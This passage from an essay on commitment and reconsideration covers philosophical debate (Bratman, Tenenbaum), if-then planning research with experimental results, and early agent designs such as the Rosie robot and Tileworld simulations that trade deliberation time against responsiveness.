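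Bratman admits that other concerns may outweigh the desire to govern one's own life over time, in which case keeping to the resolve would not be self-government. His solution therefore works only for people who have this desire, and have it strongly enough on the evening in question. He says that governing one's life over time is worth wanting for itself, and that wanting it is more than a taste for tidiness. He may be right, but his argument gives someone indifferent to it no reason to refuse a third glass.

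### Does a change of mind need a reason?

In *Minimalism about Intention*, Sergio Tenenbaum holds that intentions about the future place no special requirements on anyone. If a person does wrong by dropping one, it is because of what she judges to be good or what she is already doing.

In one example he takes from Bratman, a driver approaches a fork where both roads are equally good. The driver decides on the left road early so that he won't have to think about it with impatient drivers behind him. When he reaches the fork, he takes the right road for no reason. He will arrive at the same time and has lost nothing, so it is hard to see what was irrational. His earlier intention was useful because intentions normally last, and they can normally last without a rule that they must.

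Ferrero agrees about such ties. If two routes to a party are equally good, you may change your choice as often as you like until you phone a friend to say where you will pick him up. After that, you are committed to the route.

Larry's case is harder for Tenenbaum. Larry cannot rank being a professional footballer against being a stay-at-home father, and a difference of $200 would not settle the choice. He decides on football and spends $200 on a ball and net. The next day he drops this plan for no reason and chooses fatherhood, which needs an instructional DVD that also costs $200. He seems to have wasted $200 by changing his mind.

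Tenenbaum replies with a variation in which Larry mishears a phone call and believes his team has dropped him. He gives up football for good reason, learns of the mistake, and still chooses fatherhood. He has again paid for a useless ball and net, but he did nothing wrong in giving up the intention. Tenenbaum suggests that the first Larry looks irrational because we imagine him continuing to change his mind. Ten such changes would be foolish, since they would cost him $2,000 and achieve nothing. It doesn't follow that a single change is foolish, just as a party guest doesn't have to refuse every drink just because accepting them all would make a fool of him.

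Bratman considers the young man in Jean-Paul Sartre's story who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, but cannot rank the two. If he decides to stay and then switches, he acts on something he values each time, but the parts of his life no longer fit into one plan. Bratman thinks this lessens the young man's control over his life as a whole, while Tenenbaum thinks it need not be a failure of rationality. Both may be right, since a person can behave rationally at every step and still govern his life less well than he might.

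A requirement to persist with a decision would matter most when the options are tied or cannot be ranked, because the merits do not settle the choice. Ulysses, however, has judged that going home is better, so Tenenbaum can say that he ought to go home because of that judgement, without mentioning his intention. But this explains little once Ulysses's judgement has changed at the door. He then needs a reason not to reconsider. Of the requirements Tenenbaum examines, the one against reconsidering is the only one he does not yet reject, and he postpones his full argument against it. It rests on human limits, not on the nature of intention. His criticism therefore weakens the idea that people must always carry out their decisions, but it does not yet address Ulysses's reason for not reconsidering this one.

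For Ulysses, the three arrangements would work as follows.

| | Precommitment | Plan | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he does in advance | Goes to a lecture, or leaves a deposit with a friend | Decides to go home | Decides to go home and not to let his friends' call change that |
| Can he still enter the bar? | Not during the lecture; with the deposit, yes, but at a price | Yes, at no extra cost | Yes, at no extra cost |
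| What does he still deliberate about? | Whatever remains, such as when to leave the lecture; with the deposit, also whether the bar is worth the money | How to get home and what to do on the way, but not whether to stop at the bar | How to get home, and whether something unforeseen is a real exception, but not whether his friends' call is one |
| What ends it? | The lecture finishes or the friend returns the deposit; a change of mind is not enough | He gets home, learns something that reopens the question, or reconsiders without good reason | He gets home, meets a real exception, or reconsiders in spite of his resolve |

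## If-then plans and a simulated robot that seldom reconsiders

Psychologists have tested rules like the office worker's "Do not go in" on thousands of people since the 1990s. Around the same time, computer scientists built a related idea into programs. In both cases, the person or program chooses some of the means to a goal and then stops reconsidering them, though every option stays available.

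### Passing the start of an action to a cue

In 1993 the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguished two kinds of intention. A goal intention states what a person wants to achieve or do, such as "eat more fruit". An implementation intention, or if-then plan, states a situation and what she will do in it, such as "if I am looking for a snack, then I will eat an apple first". In *If-then planning*, Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer (2021) trace the idea to an old dispute between Kurt Lewin, who thought an intention works like a need, and Narziss Ach, who thought it was only a mental link between an expected situation and a response. Gollwitzer argued that people can have both kinds of intention.

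A person can settle on a goal and still have much to decide. Prestwich et al. (2015) describe forming an intention as the end of deliberation about a behaviour, yet only about half of the people who intend to exercise actually do. A woman who has decided to eat more fruit must still, every afternoon, notice a chance to do so, remember her goal, and choose an apple over the biscuits next to it.

The if-part of an if-then plan settles in advance when and where a person will act, and the then-part settles how. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) describe this as delegating control over the start of the action to the situation she has named. Naming the cue seems to keep it ready in her mind, so that she spots it quickly. In experiments, people with such plans noticed the cue even when it distracted them from another task. The plan also seems to tie the cue to the response, so that once she sees the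 cue she starts promptly, with little effort and without deciding again.

Holton's runner, who had resolved to get up on Saturday, needed willpower to avoid reopening the question in a warm bed. An if-then plan should make this easier, because the person is already lacing his shoes before the question comes up. Freydefont and colleagues (2016) tested whether such plans save effort in two experiments described by Bieleke and colleagues. In one, 72 students followed a moving circle with a computer mouse and had to click when a number appeared in it. Some had the goal of clicking quickly, some had the same goal in the form of an if-then plan, and some had only a general instruction to watch for numbers. The researchers measured effort by how much the brief interval before the heart pumps out blood shortened.

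On a difficult version of the task, the students with if-then plans did as well as the others while putting in less effort. On a very difficult version, they put in more effort, while the others put in less, as people do when a task begins to seem hopeless. The groups on the very difficult version had only 8 to 15 students each, so that result is suggestive at best.

### A plan that starts to cost money

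If a cue sets off the response almost by itself, a person might keep responding long after doing so stopped making sense. Legrand and colleagues (2017) tested this with 240 students in three experiments, which Bieleke and colleagues also report.

The students saw sets of four cards on a screen. Two matched the colour of a card at the top, and the students had to give the position of either one as quickly as possible. One of the matching cards always appeared before the other three, so anyone who wanted to be quick should have chosen it. One group had only the goal, "I intend to choose a correct card as quickly as possible!" The other had an if-then plan that if they saw a card of the right colour, they would press its key as quickly as possible.

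Choosing the early card then turned out to have a drawback: a burst of white noise in the first experiment, having to press the space bar repeatedly in the second, and losing money in the third. The other matching card, which appeared later, was still correct, so students could always avoid the drawback by waiting for it. The researchers counted how often students chose the early card in the first and last quarters of the session.

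| Drawback of the early card | Goal only: first quarter | Goal only: last quarter | If-then plan: first quarter | If-then plan: last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 73.6% | 60.2% | 72.4% | 70.0% |
| Repeated key presses | 73.4% | 63.4% | 73.8% | 76.6% |
| Loss of money | 59.9% | 39.0% | 72.1% | 30.5% |

When the drawback was a nuisance, the students with only a goal gradually chose the early card less often, and the students with a plan did not. When the drawback cost them money, both groups chose the card less often, by about 42 percentage points for students with a plan and 21 for those with only a goal.

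Bieleke and colleagues explain this with a theory of effort in which people work harder as a task gets harder, until the effort seems unjustified or the task impossible. A plan makes the action feel easier, which delays that point but doesn't remove it. The cue triggers the action only in service of a goal, and a person who no longer thinks the goal is worth the effort can ignore the cue.

The students may have deliberated about this, weighing the money against the speed, or they may just have learned to avoid a card that hurt. Either way, the plan did not trap them. It did hold for the noise and the key presses, and whether that was good for them depends on how much they cared about being fast. Somebody who hated the noise might have been better off drifting away with the others.

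### How much difference the plans make

In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 independent tests with more than 8,000 participants in all. People who had formed if-then plans scored 0.65 standard deviations higher on goal achievement than people who had not. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74 percent of people without one.

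The newest meta-analysis, *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), is much larger, covering 642 tests of how if-then plans affect what people think, feel and do. The effect sizes ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, so on the same reading the average planner does better than 61 to 75 percent of people without such plans. The 2006 figure is near the top of this range.

In the newer analysis, plans had larger effects when they took the if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people already strongly wanted to reach the goal. The last result fits the card experiments. A plan can help people act on a wish they already have, but it adds little if they are lukewarm about the goal.

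Gollwitzer, who proposed the method, is an author of both analyses, and they report its effect in standard deviations, which are hard to picture in ordinary life. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) ran a field trial that gives a more concrete figure. They sent a company's employees letters about flu shots. Some letters gave only the clinic details, and others also prompted employees to write down the date and time they would go. The prompt raised the share who got the shot by about 4 percentage points. The gain was modest, but the prompt added only a few lines of print and took no options away from employees.

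### Walking past another way to the goal

Deciding early how to reach a goal can make people worse at noticing other ways to reach it. Masicampo and Baumeister (2012), in *Committed But Closed-Minded*, found that making a specific plan for a goal can hinder success when the goal could also be reached in a way the plan doesn't include.

Suppose a man needs stamps today and plans to buy them when he passes the post office at five. At noon he buys a newspaper at a newsagent's that also sells stamps, but leaves without any. When he reaches the post office at five, it has closed early. Without the plan he would have been looking for stamps all day and would probably have seen them on the newsagent's counter. Because his cue was the post office, nothing at the newsagent's prompted him to think about stamps, so he never decided against buying them there.

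This seems to conflict with the card experiments, in which people readily abandoned a costly plan. The difference may be in how people learn that a plan is poor. Legrand's students lost money each time they carried out their plan, so they had repeated evidence that something was wrong. The man in the newsagent's had no such evidence until he found the post office shut. If this is right, people notice that a planned action is hurting them faster than they notice that a better one is available elsewhere. The two lines of research used different tasks, so this explanation is only a guess.

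A broader cue is one possible remedy. Epton and Armitage (2017), whose study Bieleke and colleagues summarise, gave 133 British office workers sheets on which they could draw lines from obstacles to exercise to ways of overcoming them. Some sheets listed ten specific obstacles, such as a closed gym, and others listed one, being tempted not to be active. Two months later, the workers who had drawn lines reported more physical activity than before, and a comparison group reported less. It made no difference whether the plan had ten cues or one. This partly answers Schwenkler's worry that nobody can list every way of wasting a morning, since a plan can apparently cover cases its maker did not list. It would help the man with the stamps only if he had planned "if I am in any shop, I will look for stamps".

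Bieleke and colleagues include ways of thinking, as well as actions, among the responses a person can plan in the then-part. Someone who is afraid of becoming closed-minded could therefore plan to think again at a particular signal: "If the post office is shut or I see stamps elsewhere, then I will ask what the quickest way is." She has then suspended review except at the moments when she expects to need it.

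### The filter and the override

A program that acts in a changing world has the same difficulty. Under decision theory, an agent should weigh all its options and take the best. But weighing takes time, and the world may change in the meantime so that the answer no longer applies. Michael Bratman, whose theory of planning explained the walk past the bar, worked with two artificial intelligence researchers on a design for such a program in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988). They wanted the agent's plans to limit how much it has to think.

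In their design, options come from two sources. One part of the program finds ways to achieve the ends the agent has already adopted. If the agent plans to read a certain book, this part might propose getting it from the library or the bookshop. Another part detects changes in the surroundings and proposes options the agent was not looking for. A *compatibility filter* then compares each option with the agent's existing plans. The agent deliberates about the options that pass, and its decision becomes part of its plans.

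The more detailed the agent's plans are, the more options the filter rejects. If the agent intends to buy a book with cash, the filter rejects a lunch that would use up the cash. If the agent intends only to buy the book, the same lunch passes, because the agent can still pay for the book with a credit card. This is one reason Bratman and colleagues recommend leaving plans partial until the details matter.

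The filter saves time only if checking an option is much faster than deliberating about it. They suggest crude checks, such as whether two actions overlap in time. A crude filter will make mistakes, either letting through options that conflict with the plan (a "leaky" filter) or blocking options that do not (a "clogged" one).

A filter alone would make the agent rigid, so the design includes a *filter override*, a list of conditions under which the agent considers an option even though it conflicts with the plan. If an option meets one of these conditions, the agent reopens the conflicting part of its plan and weighs it against the option. It may still decide to keep the plan. The agent is being cautious when it reopens its plan in response to a conflicting option, and bold when it carries on without reconsidering.

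Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robot called Rosie, which repairs computer equipment. When somebody reports a faulty screen, Rosie assumes that the picture tube has burnt out, as tubes often do, plans to replace it, and sets off with a new one. The cases differ in what Rosie finds on arrival.

| What Rosie finds | What it does | Was that worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, this is far cheaper than a new tube |
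| The old tube can be mended | Reconsiders, and mends it | No, mending is slightly better, but working that out took longer than it saved |
| The old tube can be mended but is near the end of its life | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, the thinking changed nothing |
| There is a spare tube on site, worse than the one it brought | Carries on | Yes, thinking would have changed nothing |
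| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them would be easy | Carries on | No, a quick look would have paid |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would keep it from important work | Carries on | Yes, although it fits the worse tube |

In the last case Rosie knowingly passes over an option it would have judged better had it thought about it. Bratman and colleagues do not count this against the robot, because the time spent thinking has to be weighed against the gain from the better tube. If Ulysses thinks again only when there are unexpected signs, he has a similar excuse for the 2 evenings out of 100 on which he wrongly walks past the bar.

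Nobody can build a robot that gets all six cases right. Rosie would need the result of its deliberation in advance to reconsider only when that will lead to a worthwhile change, and with that result it could switch without deliberating. Its designers can instead choose conditions for reconsidering that work out well on average.

For example, suppose Rosie takes 5 minutes to weigh an alternative. If tubes are expensive, and one alternative in four saves the equivalent of an hour's work, reconsidering saves 15 minutes on average, which is well worth the 5 minutes it takes. If the tubes are much alike, and one alternative in four saves 4 minutes, reconsidering saves 1 minute on average and takes 5, so Rosie should ignore spare tubes, even though it will sometimes fit a worse one. Any change that reduces pointless thinking will also make Rosie miss some real improvements.

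A programmer may not know these figures in advance. Bratman and colleagues mention that the agent could adjust its own override, making it less sensitive when too much thinking leads nowhere and more sensitive when the agent keeps missing opportunities.

*Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, uses formal logic to describe how an agent narrows its options. Their example is a politician named Phil, who can run for reelection to the House of Representatives, run for the Senate, or retire. He believes that he could retire but doesn't seriously consider it, so he compares only the other two options. In the terms used for Ulysses, retiring is feasible but not admissible.

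### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Pollack and Marc Ringuette (1990) built a simulation called Tileworld to find out how such agents perform. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by carrying tiles to holes and filling them. Objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets. The researchers made the world artificial so that they could change one thing at a time.

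Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified simulation to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before they reconsider, with cautious ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time on reviews that changed nothing. When the world changed fast, the cautious agents did better because they noticed when a plan had become pointless and could take new opportunities.

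A small example shows why the order reverses. Suppose every hole is ten steps away, and each step or stop to think takes one tick. The bold agent walks to the hole and then chooses the next one, which takes 11 ticks. The cautious agent stops to think after every step and needs 20. But some holes vanish as soon as the agent sets off. The bold agent still spends 11 ticks walking to the empty place and choosing again, while the cautious one finds out at its first stop, after 2. A third agent walks straight on like the bold one but stops to think if it sees its hole vanish, so it also spends only 2 ticks.

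| Share of holes that vanish | Bold: ticks per hole filled | Cautious: ticks per hole filled | Thinks only if its hole vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 20 | 11 |
| Half | 22 | 22 | 13 |
| Four-fifths | 55 | 28 | 19 |

The bold and cautious agents do equally well when half the holes vanish. The third agent is never worse than either, because it has what Bratman and colleagues wanted from an override, a sign that is quick to check and usually means that thinking will be worthwhile. The example assumes that the agent can see its hole from a distance without losing any time. If looking took as long as thinking, the third agent would be no better than the cautious one.

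Pollack repeated the comparison in a more complex Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel, build stockpiles and match the shapes of tiles and holes for extra points. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports that the experiment tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination, or 7,854 trials in all. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before it had finished its plan, while the least committed one interrupted itself to weigh every change it perceived.

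Agents that committed more strongly tended to score higher. The table shows the most committed agent's advantage over the least committed at some of the rates, as a t-value, which compares the gap in average scores with the variation between trials. With this many trials, a value above about 2 would rarely arise by chance alone.

| Rate of change | t-value of the advantage |
|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.1 |
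| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 3.2 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.7 |

The gap was only about 0.11 on a normalised score at its largest, but it rose and fell in much the same way. In the slowest world, the filter had few new options to screen out, and there was usually enough time to think about them anyway. Scores also varied a lot between trials, because an agent sometimes had an easy run and completed everything. In the fastest world, both agents completed only a few tasks and scored almost equally badly.

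Between these extremes, Pollack sees two opposing effects as the world speeds up. The agent loses more with each moment it spends thinking, which favours commitment. But it also completes a smaller share of the tasks on offer, so missing a good one matters more, which favours reconsideration. Beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed did not improve its score, and making it less committed did not lower it further.

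Pollack presents the new results as a replication and extension of Kinny and Georgeff's, but Pollack's committed agent never fell behind, whereas their bold agents did worse than the cautious ones in fast worlds. The two studies used different worlds and somewhat different kinds of filtering. Pollack's strategy also kept an override for options that looked important at first sight, which probably protected the committed agent from the worst consequences of its persistence.

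In all these experiments the programmers chose a policy beforehand and the agent kept it throughout. Ten years after Kinny and Georgeff, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent choose as it went along. They treated thinking as one more action that the agent could take, with a value of its own:

value of thinking = expected improvement in what the agent does next − cost of the time it takes

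At each point the agent thinks if this value is greater than zero and otherwise carries out the next step of its plan. In Tileworld this agent did better than agents with fixed policies, whether bold or cautious. But the researchers told it how likely the world was to change, and those odds stayed the same throughout. An agent that had to learn the odds would sometimes misjudge when to think.

These programs are now historical, but the question of when to stop looking and act remains open. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, studied programs that repair software and often change the code before they have looked at enough of it. Holding back each change until the program had gathered evidence specified for that task raised the success rate by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points on 500 tasks and reduced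 the text the models processed by up to 12.1 percent. This method adds a condition on when a program should first settle on a repair, which the Tileworld experiments did not address.

### A locked account and a suspended review

A locked savings account removes the option of spending the money early, but the saver can still compare her other options as often as she likes. An if-then plan leaves all her options open and works by keeping her from comparing them.

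The saver who had to choose between toys and books could have relied on the plan "if it is 1 December, then I will buy the toys". She would have missed the better present, but she could have paid for the car repair that the account blocked. An override for broken cars and new enthusiasms would have allowed for both the repair and the better present, as long as she could recognise these exceptions with little thought and did not treat the November treat as one of them.

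She might well have done so. Legrand's students kept to their plan through noise and tedious key presses but dropped it when it lost them money, which was sensible because the loss was real. To a present-biased saver in November, giving up the treat also looks like a real loss. If she drops plans that seem to lose her too much, as readily as the students did, she will drop this one in the very weeks she made it for. The account still binds her in November, whatever she thinks of the toys by then.

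The account is less useful for getting her to deposit money. Like the Green Bank's clients in Mindanao, she still has to decide each week whether to pay in. An if-then plan such as "if I am paid, then I will go to the bank before I go to the market" would settle that decision without locking anything, and she could still go to the market first. When she does go to the bank, the account's lock keeps her from taking the money out again.
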